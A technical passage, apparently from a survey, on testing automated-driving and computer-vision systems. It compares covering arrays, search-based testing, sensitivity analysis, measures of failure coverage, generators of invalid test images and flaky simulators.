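In *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied the method to image datasets. Their example, a child crossing at a junction, has ten factors, including the time of day, rain, the road surface and the child's contrast with the background. Ruling out wet or icy roads without reflections left 9,216 of the 11,520 combinations. The open-source tool PICT covered all 321 possible pairs of values with 21 tests. The minimum is 20, because the two factors with the most values have five and four.

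Random selection did fairly well at first. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs, or 9%, and 50 tests still missed about three. A covering array is most useful for these last few pairs. It can also build on existing tests. The engineers' eight existing scenes contained 175 of the pairs, and PICT covered the rest with only 15 more scenes.

Gladisch and colleagues then checked two public datasets. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, had no detailed record of the conditions in each image, so they used its object labels. They treated each of 34 classes, such as "tunnel" or "bicycle", as a factor with two values, present and absent, which gives 2,244 possible pairs of values. The training images contained 89.8% of these pairs and the validation images 82.9%, partly because no validation image showed a tunnel. AEV, a newer and larger dataset, contained 96.4% of its 2,812 possible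 pairs.

Some of the missing pairs were not real gaps. The label for the recording car itself has the same value in every training image, so any pair with the other value is missing. The percentages also don't cover fog or low sun, which are not object classes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* later described a workflow in which large general-purpose networks add the missing descriptions and a combinatorial search looks for groups of images with many errors. At Bosch, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues have worked on using synthetic images to fill gaps in datasets.

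### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

A single image is enough to count a pair as covered, but it says little about a neural network, which may find one pedestrian in fog and miss the next. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, therefore apply each combination of changes to a whole dataset. The score of a test is the share of images that the network still gets right. This takes thousands of passes through the network per test, so their tool runs only the simpler combinations and predicts the others:

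1. The tester chooses some changes to the images, such as blur, contrast and scale, each with a severity from 0 to 5. Three changes give 6³ = 216 tests: one with unchanged images, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three.
2. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two changes. It processes the images in batches and stops a test early when the latest batches give almost the same score.
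3. It trains a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees whose predictions it averages, on the results of the 91 tests.
4. The forest predicts the scores of the 125 tests with three changes. The tester can then ask for the average score in any part of the space, such as all tests with a blur above 2.

The forest does not assume that the changes act independently. Arif and colleagues point out that multiplying scores would be enough if they did. If three changes on their own give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, independence predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three. To check for independence, the tester can take each test with two changes and compare the predicted score r with the measured score r̂ on N images:

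χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r) / N)

If the changes are independent, each test adds about 1 to this sum on average. A measured score of 0.60 instead of the expected 0.72 on 1,000 images adds about 71, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, multiplying the scores counts the network's ordinary errors more than once. The driving-scene detector in the study was right on 82.2% of unchanged images. Two changes with no effect would each score 0.822, and multiplying those scores would give 0.676 for both changes together instead of 0.822. Dividing the product by the score for unchanged images would correct this.

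Arif and colleagues tried the method on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in driving scenes, recognising traffic signs, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an error below 7% for the average scores and 60% to 80% fewer passes through the networks. Most of the saving comes from skipping the 125 tests, 58% of the total. Stopping early raised the saving to between 61.6% and 83% on the four image tasks but made no difference on the question task.

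They also tried four changes at once. Only 171 of the resulting 1,296 tests have two changes or fewer, yet a forest trained on these was about as accurate as with three changes. It also did better than a forest trained on 171 randomly selected tests.

An average error can hide large errors in individual tests. If the true scores of two tests are 0.9 and 0.3 and the forest predicts 0.6 for both, its average prediction is exactly right, but it has missed a failure if the network must score at least 0.5 in every condition. More than 90% of the individual predictions were within 0.1 of the true score, but this includes the 91 tests used to train the forest. If all the larger errors were among the other 125 tests, up to one in six of those predictions could be off by more than 0.1.

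The error was also larger where all three changes had a severity of 3 or more. TestifAI runs none of these 27 tests, and their predicted average was off by up to 0.109, above the 7% in the main result. One likely reason is that a decision tree predicts the average of similar training results, so the forest cannot predict a score below the lowest one in its training data. When three severe changes together do more damage than any two, its prediction is too high. Arif and colleagues recommend running a few tests with three changes if the tester suspects this.

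### Five detectors and a stop sign

Running every combination avoids these prediction errors, but it is practical only for a short list of factors. Vassilev and colleagues did this in their stop-sign study at NIST, using 972 simulated drives. Fog density was 0%, 33% or 67% on the simulator's scale, and the sun was 10° below the horizon or 23° or 57° above it. The other factors were cloud, rain, the sun's compass direction and how much of the sign was hidden.

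The researchers ran five detectors at each distance from the sign: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. They averaged the detectors' confidence, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 by the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m and stay at or above that level from then on.

Thicker fog lowered YOLOv8's confidence at every degree of obstruction, and hiding part of the sign delayed detection. The researchers ran another 1,056 drives in harsher conditions and with more kinds of obstruction, including changes to the signs' colours and texture. The table lists six of the drives that they describe in detail.

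| Weather | Stop sign | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Reliable from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | partly hidden by an ambulance | 0 | 13 m |
| Rain at night | partly hidden by an ambulance | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Rain and cloud by day | partly hidden by an ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | partly hidden by an ambulance | near 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Clear day | altered colours and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
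| Dense fog, low sun | altered colours and texture | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance alone makes the detectors fail, so adding rain or fog cannot turn a pass into a failure and only delays detection by another metre or two. An interaction would be clearer if the detectors passed with the ambulance alone and with fog alone but failed with both. For the altered sign, the effect of bad weather depends on the distance. Fog and low sun cut the confidence at 25.55 m from 0.40 to 0.02, yet the detectors became reliable sooner than on the clear day.

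The study measures sensitivity as the disagreement among different detectors under the same conditions. This is not a Sobol index, which compares one result under different conditions. The 972 drives also contain enough data to calculate Sobol indices, for example for the average confidence at 25.55 m, assuming each value of a factor is equally likely.

Vassilev and colleagues call the full grid a basic limitation because it kept them from testing more factors or finer steps. They suggest random sampling or a search instead. A covering array that includes every pair of factor values in this grid would need at least 12 drives, but 12 would be too few to measure each factor's effect reliably.

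### Covering arrays compared with search

Franz Wotawa's group at Graz University of Technology and its partners have compared covering arrays with search on two prototype automatic emergency braking systems. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) varied the number, speed and position of other vehicles and pedestrians, but not the road layout. They counted five types of crash as failures: into the vehicle in front, or into the front or side of the first or second pedestrian.

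All methods used the same list of values. A covering array for pairs of factors had 978 tests, and one for combinations of three had 21,418. The search was a genetic algorithm that minimised the time to collision, running for five generations from 40 starting tests. Six such searches together made one set of roughly 1,000 tests. The search and random testing had ten sets each, and the table gives averages over these sets, calculated from the published counts.

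| Method | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Search | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Array for pairs | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Array for three factors | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The search caused by far the most crashes per test, but the array for pairs found more types of crash. On system 1, crashes with the first pedestrian were easy to cause because this pedestrian came from the right and could be hidden by parked cars. The search concentrated on these crashes and seldom found any with the second pedestrian. It covered only about 75% of all pairs of values, compared with 80% for random testing.

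This weakness comes partly from the search algorithm used, whose single score for time to collision did not reward finding a different type of crash. MOSA, which treats each requirement as a separate objective, would stop favouring crashes with the first pedestrian once it had found one. The pairwise tests also came from only one array, so their lead in crash types is less certain than an average over ten arrays would be.

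On system 1, the larger array may have found crashes with the vehicle in front only because it had more tests than the array for pairs, which found none. The larger array found two in 21,418 tests, about the same rate as random testing, which found one in 9,780. The number of tests does not explain the crashes into the front of the second pedestrian on system 2. The larger array found 286 of them, while neither random testing nor the search found any.

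Three factors were therefore enough to produce every type of crash, but a crash type can have several causes, and some of those causes may involve more than three. In an earlier paper, *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing* (2021), Klück, Wotawa and colleagues studied crashes that a search had found in two emergency braking systems. They concluded that a critical scenario becomes highly probable only when at least four factors interact. The array for pairs in the 2023 study contained only 13% of all combinations of four values. Klück and colleagues leave open how many factors an array should combine for automated driving.

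### Failures that each method misses

A covering array uses only the values the tester lists, whereas a search can adjust them. *Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving functions* (Felbinger, Klück and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the main difference between the methods. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian starts walking between 1.7 and 1.9 s into the run. An array with start times of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 s never causes the collision, however many factors it combines. A search that minimises the distance between the car and the pedestrian can start from a near miss at 1.25 s and move the start time towards the collision.

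The array can also contain the dangerous pair and still miss the failure. If fog and low sun occur together in only one test, and the car is driving very slowly in it, the car may stop in time. Speed is then a third factor in the failure, and an array that covers every combination of three factors would include fog and low sun at a higher speed. For a neural network, the tester should also repeat each combination with different pedestrians and backgrounds, because these can determine whether the detector fails.

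A search works poorly when the scores of passing tests don't indicate that a failure is nearby. Suppose a detector misses cyclists only in tunnels and works equally well everywhere else. A test with a cyclist on an open road and a test with a car in a tunnel both score as well as any other passing test, so the scores don't guide the search toward combining the two. A pairwise covering array always includes a cyclist in a tunnel if both values are listed for testing.

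A search can also find one group of failures and keep testing around it. Sorokin and colleagues tried to prevent this in NSGA-II by rewarding tests that differ from earlier ones and by regularly renewing part of the population. These changes reduced the gap between NSGA-II and random testing in covering failure-causing inputs by 52.1% on average, but NSGA-II still did no better than random testing.

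## Using search and sensitivity analysis together

A search and a sensitivity analysis need different tests, but a tester often has to do both with a limited number of simulations. The tester can first find out which factors matter and then search only those, but this screening can remove a factor on which a rare failure depends. The tester can also search first and analyse the results afterwards, but the usual formulas then give wrong sensitivity indices.

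### Screening the factors before a search

Each factor in a search space multiplies the number of combinations, so testers want to leave out the ones that hardly matter. A practitioner in the interview study *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) called for more research on how to choose the factors systematically. Gladisch, Heinzemann and Woehrle (2022), in *Verification of Computer Vision Models*, a Bosch patent application, describe one way to do it:

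1. Experts list the factors that could affect a vision network and give each a range or a list of values.
2. A program samples the combinations thinly, for example by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many bands as there are tests and uses every band once. A simulator such as CARLA draws the images.
3. The network processes the images, and the program scores its outputs against the correct ones.
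4. The program calculates how much the score varies with each factor and ranks the factors.
5. It drops weak factors, narrows the ranges of others and can add values where the network needs closer testing.
6. It tests the remaining combinations densely, using search, combinatorial testing or random sampling.

In the application, for example, five of the nine factors keep all their values: the car's starting point, the camera's pitch and roll, the water on the road and the sun's compass direction. The other four change.

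| Factor | Values before screening | Values after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Camera yaw | −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 | dropped |
| Cloud | 0, 33, 66, 100 | 0, 33, 66, 85 |
| Rain | 0, 50, 100 | 0, 50, 70, 75, 80, 85 |
| Sun's elevation | −10, 0, 33, 66, 100 | −10, 0, 33, 66 |

The number of possible tests falls from 945,000 to 302,400, although rain now has twice as many values. The ranking can also determine when testing stops. In another example, the program stops once it has covered 95% of the sun's compass directions and 60% of the rain values. The threshold for the sun is higher because the network is more sensitive to it.

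The new list contains no rain above 85. If the ODD includes such rain, a tester needs a separate reason to leave it out, because a score that hardly varies between 85 and 100 may mean that the network handles all of this rain or fails in all of it.

Gladisch and colleagues also suggest testing factors with a sensitivity score above 80% most densely, testing those between 50% and 80% less densely, and omitting the rest. These scores can hardly be first-order indices, because those of independent factors add up to at most 100%, so only one factor could exceed 50%. In the application's own example, one factor causes 50% of the variance, a second causes 20%, and their interaction causes 30%. A 50% threshold on first-order indices would remove the second factor, although it contributes to half of the variance through its own effect and the interaction. However, the application allows the tester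 to treat a strong interaction as a new factor.

The application reports no experiments, so it does not show how many failures the shorter list would miss. *Using Sensitivity Analysis and Search-Based Testing* (Gladisch and Heinzemann, 2023) later applied the combination to verifying a vision function.

### Dropping a factor that a failure needs

Sparse sampling can miss a rare failure. If one combination in 1,000 fails, 200 random tests have an 82% chance of containing no failure. The ranking then reflects only how the score varies among passing tests, and the factors behind the failure may be ranked last.

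Even a perfect ranking can mislead a search. Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga (2018), in *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection*, show this with a standard test function of two factors, each between −10 and 10:

f = (x₁ − 1)² + 2(2x₂² − x₁)²

The search minimizes f, as it would minimize the distance to a pedestrian. The first-order index is close to 1 for x₂ and rounds to 0 for x₁, so a tester would normally fix x₁, for instance at its mean of 0. The function then becomes 1 + 8x₂⁴, which never falls below 1. With x₁ free, it reaches 0 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ±0.71. (The paper puts the minimum at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the formula gives 2.) If a failure means a value below 0.5, the search cannot find one with x₁ fixed at 0.

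Total indices would not help here. The formula gives x₁ a total index of about 0.01, so most testers would still drop it. The function rises to more than 88,000 in the corners of the search space, and nearly all of its variance comes from values far from any failure. A distance score can behave the same way if it varies by tens of metres in harmless runs and by centimetres in dangerous ones.

Spagnol and colleagues therefore set the result to 1 if f is among the lowest values, such as the lowest 20%, and to 0 otherwise, before they calculate the sensitivity. This is a form of target sensitivity analysis with a threshold loose enough to leave plenty of tests on both sides. A tester with 2,000 random runs and three collisions could rank the factors by how much they affect whether a run is among the 100 closest approaches. The ranking is valid for near misses, so the tester still has to assume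 that collisions depend on the same factors.

The loose threshold is needed because ranking factors for real failures takes many runs. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* gives an example with four factors where about 1.4% of runs fail. Estimating the Sobol indices for failure used 600,000 runs, which would take 69 days at ten seconds per run.

In the same example, the first-order reliability method (FORM) needed only 39 runs. FORM searches for the most likely failing input and treats the boundary of the failure region as flat at that point. The direction the boundary faces there shows how much each factor contributes. FORM attributed 68% to one factor, 30% to another, 2% to a third and nothing to the fourth. It combines search and sensitivity analysis in very few runs, but this example suits it because the boundary really is flat. The shares can be wrong if the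 boundary is strongly curved, and FORM would miss a second failure region elsewhere.

*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) distinguishes knowing which factors contribute to a critical result from knowing which of their values do. A sensitivity index may show that fog matters without showing whether failures start at a visibility of 200 m or 50 m. Testers can then search over the factors with high indices for that limit.

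A tester can also reduce the risk by letting the dropped factors vary at random during the dense tests. If a failure requires one particular angle out of the five camera yaw angles, each test then has a one in five chance of including it, rather than no chance if yaw is fixed at another angle. The patent application also allows another round of tests in which the program adds dropped factors back.

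### The DENSO and AIT studies

Search is harder when factors outside the algorithm's input vary, because the same input can then get different scores. Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023) worked with many such factors in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*. The team, from the car supplier DENSO, the Austrian Institute of Technology and a university in Lucca, used CARLA to test a simple emergency braking function in a scenario where one car follows another on a motorway and the car in front brakes hard.

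The search varied only the following car's speed, from 9 to 11 m/s, and the distance at which its brakes engage, from 25 to 45 m. Every run also needed values for more than 25 other parameters, including the weather, the vehicle model and the exact starting positions. A run counted as critical if the car came closer than a calculated safe distance and did not brake hard enough.

Molin and colleagues compared two ways to choose 70 runs. A Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly over the search space, found two critical runs. GLIS, an optimiser that uses a surrogate model and a bonus for inputs far from earlier ones, found 11. Most of its later runs combined a high speed with a short braking distance.

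An engineer can use the 11 critical runs to decide where to look more closely, but only the Halton sample can be used to estimate how often the function fails, and that estimate is very rough. Even with 70 independent random runs, two failures would be compatible with any failure rate from about 0.3% to 10%. Molin and colleagues note that testers use both strategies in practice.

DENSO and AIT later added sensitivity analysis. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents a method that helps testers choose a scenario's parameters by measuring how each one affects the scenario's criticality. The researchers tested it on a motorway scenario with three search methods that differed in how strongly they concentrate on the worst results so far. Reducing the uncertainty from the parameters helped some of the methods find critical scenarios,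 and the inputs remained as varied as before.

Screening helped only some of the three methods, so it cannot be assumed to improve every search. This may be because a method that concentrates on the best inputs found so far relies more on similar inputs getting similar scores than a method that explores widely does. The evidence also comes from a single motorway scenario.

### Indices from a search archive

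The tests that a search has already run seem to provide data for a sensitivity analysis without further testing. Suppose a search has tested the detector that misses pedestrians only when fog and low sun occur together. As before, each condition is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. The search's archive contains 100 tests.

| Conditions | Share of all cases | Tests in the archive | Misses |
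|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, high sun | 25% | 5 | 0 |
| Clear air, low sun | 25% | 5 | 0 |
| Fog, high sun | 25% | 5 | 0 |
| Fog, low sun | 25% | 85 | 85 |

The detector misses 0.25 of all pedestrians, but the miss rate in the archive is 0.85. The archive also gives the wrong first-order index for fog. Fog is present in 90 of the 100 tests, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 85 of those 90 (94.4%) and in none of the tests in clear air. The variance of these two rates is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.944² = 0.080. The variance of the result is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the index is 0.080 / 0.1275 = 0.63 instead of 1/3.

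Low sun also gets 0.63. The two indices add up to 1.26, which is impossible for independent factors, and the interaction comes out at −0.26. The ODD factors in this example are independent, but the search made them dependent by testing fog and low sun mostly together.

A tester can tell that something is wrong when the indices sum to more than 1, but they can also be misleading when they sum to exactly 1. Suppose another archive has 81 tests in fog with low sun, nine in each of the two cells with only one of these conditions, and one in clear air with high sun. Fog and low sun are now independent within the archive. Each first-order index is 0.47 and the interaction is 0.05, so the indices add up to 1. But the true interaction is 1/3, and a tester relying on these values would conclude that each factor acts almost entirely alone.

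Weighting the tests can correct the first archive. Each test's weight is its cell's true share divided by the cell's share of the archive, which is 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.29 for fog with low sun and 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 for each other cell. With these weights, the miss rate is 0.25 and both first-order indices are 1/3.

However, the result now depends heavily on the 15 tests with large weights. If the detector also missed one pedestrian in ten in clear air with high sun, five tests there would contain no miss 59% of the time. If the search had never visited that cell, no weight could replace the missing tests. The whole weight would fall on the other three cells, and the estimated miss rate would be 1/3 instead of 1/4.

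With more factors, most cells are empty. Ten factors with four values each have over a million combinations, so even 10,000 tests leave about 99% of them empty. The tester could form cells from only two or three factors, but the search also selects dangerous values of the other factors within each cell. For example, nearly all the tests in fog with low sun might involve a fast car, which would make the failure rate in that cell too high as well.

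### Why a Pareto front cannot cover a failure region

Search data can exaggerate how common failures are. Sorokin and colleagues argue that a search based on Pareto fronts also gives an incomplete picture of the failures, even if it works perfectly.

Their argument holds only if there are at least two fitness functions and the failure criterion leaves room for all the scores to vary. In the valet parking test, for example, a failure is any run in which the car is both close enough to the pedestrian and fast enough. These failures fill an area on a graph of closeness and speed. The Pareto front cannot fill that area because it is only a line along the outer edge of the possible results, where the car can come no closer without also being slower.

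The same applies to the inputs. The valet parking test has three factors, so the failing inputs fill a volume. According to Sorokin and colleagues, the set of inputs on the Pareto front has at least one dimension fewer, so it is at most a surface within that volume. The better the algorithm finds the front, the less its search is directed at the rest of the volume. Sorokin and colleagues also assume that every factor and every score contributes something the others don't, and suggest using sensitivity analysis to check this.

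The claim about the inputs is not true for every search. Suppose two factors place each test at a point on a map, and three scores measure its distance from the three corners of a triangle. Moving from any point inside the triangle towards one corner increases the distance to at least one other. No point inside dominates another, so the Pareto-optimal inputs fill the whole triangle. With more scores than factors, a front can therefore cover an area, contrary to the argument. Scores with flat stretches, such as a distance that is zero in every collision, can have the same effect.

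An algorithm such as NSGA-II also runs many other tests while searching for the Pareto front, and some of these fail too. Experiments are needed to determine how well all its failures together cover the region.

### Measuring the coverage

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues first approximated the failure region with a grid. For valet parking, they kept the failing inputs from their 15,625 grid runs as a reference set Z. They then calculated the average distance from each reference failure z to the nearest failure a in the set A that the search had found:

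CID = (1/|Z|) Σ min |z − a|

CID stands for Coverage Inverted Distance, and lower values mean better coverage. For example, suppose a pedestrian's start time is the only factor and the reference failures are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s. A search that finds failures at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 s has a CID of 1.92 s. A search that finds only two, at 1.8 and 4.1 s, has a CID of 0.62 s, because every reference failure is within 1.1 s of one of them. Finding more failures can lower the CID but never raise it.

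Sorokin and colleagues compared random search, NSGA-II, the diversified NSGA-II with its two changes from DeepJanus, and OMOPSO, a version of particle swarm optimisation that optimises several scores at once. Each method had 2,000 runs per search for valet parking, and they repeated every search ten times. The table gives the average CID for the three failure criteria.

| Criterion | Share of grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
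|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Small | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the best average every time. The second system tested was the classifier for handwritten digits. Its experiments used 1,000 evaluations per search, 20 different images of a 5 as starting points and a separate set of three failure criteria. Random search also covered the classifier's failures best. Across both systems, it was significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the comparison with NSGA-II under the strictest parking criterion, where the difference could be due to chance.

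For example, in single searches under the most lenient parking criterion, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found only 89, but NSGA-II's failures lay close together, while the random ones were spread over the whole failure region. The NSGA-II archive is also biased towards failures, which make up 21% of its 2,000 runs, about six times the 3.6% share on the grid. The share for random search, 4.5%, is much closer to the grid's.

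Diversification reduced the difference in CID between NSGA-II and random search by an average of 60.6% for parking and 43.7% for digits. Sorokin and colleagues report the average of these two figures, 52.1%. Random search was still significantly better under four of the six criteria. It also led under the other two, the stricter parking criteria, but not significantly.

### How far the result extends

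The experiments used search spaces small enough for a grid, and the failures were not very rare. In valet parking, 2,000 random runs contain about eight failures even under the strictest criterion. If only one input in 10,000 failed, 2,000 runs would have an 18% chance of containing any failure, so random testing would usually cover none. Random testing's lead over NSGA-II also became less certain as the criterion became stricter. The result therefore does not show that random testing covers failures best in a search space with ten factors.

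The study also tested only algorithms based on Pareto fronts and left out DeepHyperion, which fills a map of features and so rewards variety directly. Other studies that measured the diversity of failures got conflicting results. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Hamid Ebadi's group found that a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random search, whereas Dmytro Humeniuk's group found that random tests were more diverse than those from NSGA-II.

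CID also depends on units, because the printed formula does not rescale the factors. Unless the researchers rescaled them beforehand, the start time, which ranges over 5 s, counts far more than the speed multiplier, which ranges only from 0.1 to 1. A method that spread its tests well over the start times would then get a good CID even if it covered the speeds badly.

Sorokin and colleagues stress that NSGA-II still finds a first failure faster than random search. On average, it needed 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations under the three parking criteria, while random search needed 5, 7 and 10. But the first comparison looks doubtful. If an iteration means 40 runs, the size of NSGA-II's population, a random iteration should contain a failure 77% of the time when 3.6% of the space fails, so random search should need little more than one iteration on average. The advantage under the stricter criteria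 is more plausible, because failures there are rare enough for guidance to help.

### Collecting data for both purposes

The simplest way to get reliable indices is to keep a separate sample that the search has not influenced. A tester with a budget of 2,000 runs could use 500 for a sensitivity analysis and 1,500 for a search. With three factors, 500 runs are enough to estimate Sobol indices using the two-table scheme with N = 100, although estimates from so few runs are rough. The search can then start from the worst of these 500 runs instead of a new random population. The tester must record which runs belong to which sample, since mixing them would bias the indices again.

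In valet parking, 500 spread-out runs would contain about 18 failures under the most lenient criterion and two under the strictest. Two failures are too few to calculate sensitivity indices for failure, but the tester can still calculate them for the distance and the speed, or for the worst 10% of runs.

A surrogate model can make better use of a small sample if the tester checks it outside the failure region. Suppose a surrogate trained on the archive of 100 detector tests predicts a miss for every input. It is right on 85% of the archive but only 25% of random cases. Held-back archive tests would not expose the problem, because most of them come from the same cell. The tester should instead hold back tests from the separate sample and compare the surrogate's errors in different parts of the search space. Sensitivity indices computed from this surrogate would be useless because its predictions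 never vary.

Weights work better if the tester plans them in advance, as in importance sampling. The tester then draws each test from a known distribution and can calculate how much more likely a dangerous input is in the sample than in the ODD. A genetic algorithm chooses its tests through a long chain of selections and mutations, so the probability that it chooses a given input is hard to calculate. This is why *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* takes its failures from methods that estimate the probability of a rare event.

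Two engineers in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* warned that a search can find unrealistic or extremely improbable scenarios, and asked for search methods that account for a scenario's probability. A tester could multiply the severity of each failure by how often its conditions occur, so that a moderate failure in common drizzle counts for more than a severe one in a once-a-decade storm. But if the search then avoids the storm, its archive will contain even fewer tests in those conditions, so the separate sample must still include them.

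## Whether a simulated failure is a real one

A search algorithm selects tests that lower its score, whether the driving software or the test itself causes the low score. Checking that a collision was avoidable removes only some of the false failures. A generated image may show nothing that a person could label, or a simulator may give a different result when the same test is repeated. Two simulators may give different results for the same test, and a failure that occurs in both may still never occur on a road. Testers have ways to deal with each of these problems, but most of these methods also discard some real failures.

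### Images without a clear label

A function that computes square roots can reject a negative number, but a neural network that classifies animals accepts a picture of a car and returns the name of an animal. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines a valid input as one that a person who knows the subject can confidently give a label from the network's domain. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since people can still recognise a dog in a heavily altered photograph.

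A valid image can also produce a false failure. Most generators start from an image with a known label and make small changes to it, on the assumption that these preserve the label. If the changes turn a 5 into a 6 and the network outputs "6", the network is correct, but the generator records a failure.

Riccio and Tonella checked five generators on three image collections: handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, a large set of everyday objects. The generators had to preserve the label "5" for digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Each produced 100 apparent failures for each of the two digit collections and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet. Two of 220 participants judged each image, and the results exclude images on which they disagreed. The second figure in each pair below is the share of valid images that kept their label.

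| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits: valid, label kept | House numbers: valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | brightness or patches of pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% |
| DLFuzz | faint noise on the pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% |
| Sinvad | input of a generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | inner layers of a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% |
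| DeepJanus | control points of the digit's outline | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% |

Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of reported failures that are real. For Sinvad on house numbers, this is 0.90 × 0.09, or about 8%. Its images look like house numbers, but most no longer show a 5. The true proportions may be lower, because the two judges agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house-number images, and the disputed ones were probably the least clear.

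Checking thousands of images by hand is impractical, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. One is SelfOracle, the failure predictor from the comparison with Foresee. Both reject images that they reproduce badly, usually because the images are unlike the training data. On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images.

However, an unusual image can still be clear. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines, and people recognised a digit in 46 of the 76 outlines on which they agreed. SelfOracle rejected all 46. Both validators also accepted every ImageNet picture, including some from Sinvad that people found meaningless. If an ODD includes snow but the training images contain little of it, such a validator may reject the snow scenes that the tester most needs.

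Some newer generators, such as Mimicry, treat a change of label as part of the search, although people still have to judge which class an image shows. Simulators avoid most of this problem because they record which object each pixel belongs to, and these labels stay correct as long as nothing alters the image afterwards.

### Tests that both pass and fail

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran the same scene twice with the driving system Pylot in the CARLA simulator. The car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in the other, and both runs looked realistic. With a simpler driving system, the car drove normally in one repetition, but in another it left the road, crossed into a car park and crashed into a building.

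Amini and colleagues measure this in two ways. A test's soft flakiness is the difference between its highest and lowest scores over repeated runs. The test is hard flaky if some runs pass and others fail. Suppose three runs give smallest distances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0 m. The soft flakiness is 0.9 m, and the test is also hard flaky because only the last run is a collision.

In random tests of five combinations of simulator and driving system, 4% to 68% of the tests had notable variation in their scores, and 1% to 74% were hard flaky, depending on the combination. The lowest rate came from a setup that tested only lane keeping. TransFuser produced considerably more flaky tests than Pylot, and BeamNG more than CARLA, although the two simulators ran different driving systems.

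Other studies report rates within this range. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of the tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers discarded them. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025) that a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky because of simulator bugs, the rendering engine and similar causes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and concurrency as causes. With concurrency, programs run in parallel and do not always finish in the same order. Fixing the simulator's random seed therefore doesn't guarantee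 identical runs.

Flakiness affects a search more than it affects a fixed set of tests, because the search selects extreme results. Suppose 50 tests all have a true smallest distance of 1.0 m, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the variation is normally distributed, the lowest of the 50 results will be about 0.33 m on average. The search then continues from the test that produced it, although that test is no more dangerous than the others.

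Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each test once with random testing that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The repeated version found between 12 and 888 more failures. Some increase is unavoidable, since a test with a 20% chance of failing has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five runs. But the increase was large enough that two studies can report very different failure counts for the same system only because one of them repeated its tests.

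### How many repetitions a tester needs

The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know. Let q be the flip rate, the share of runs in which a test gives its less common result. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs include both results is 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who wants to know the more common result can instead take the majority of an odd number of runs. The table gives the runs needed for a 95% chance of success in each case.

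| Flip rate | Runs to see both results | Runs for a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 |
| 10% | 29 | 3 |
| 25% | 11 | 9 |
| 40% | 7 | over 60 |

When a test's result rarely flips between runs, the flip is hard to detect but seldom changes the majority result. Frequent flips show up quickly, but the tester needs many runs to find out which result is more common.

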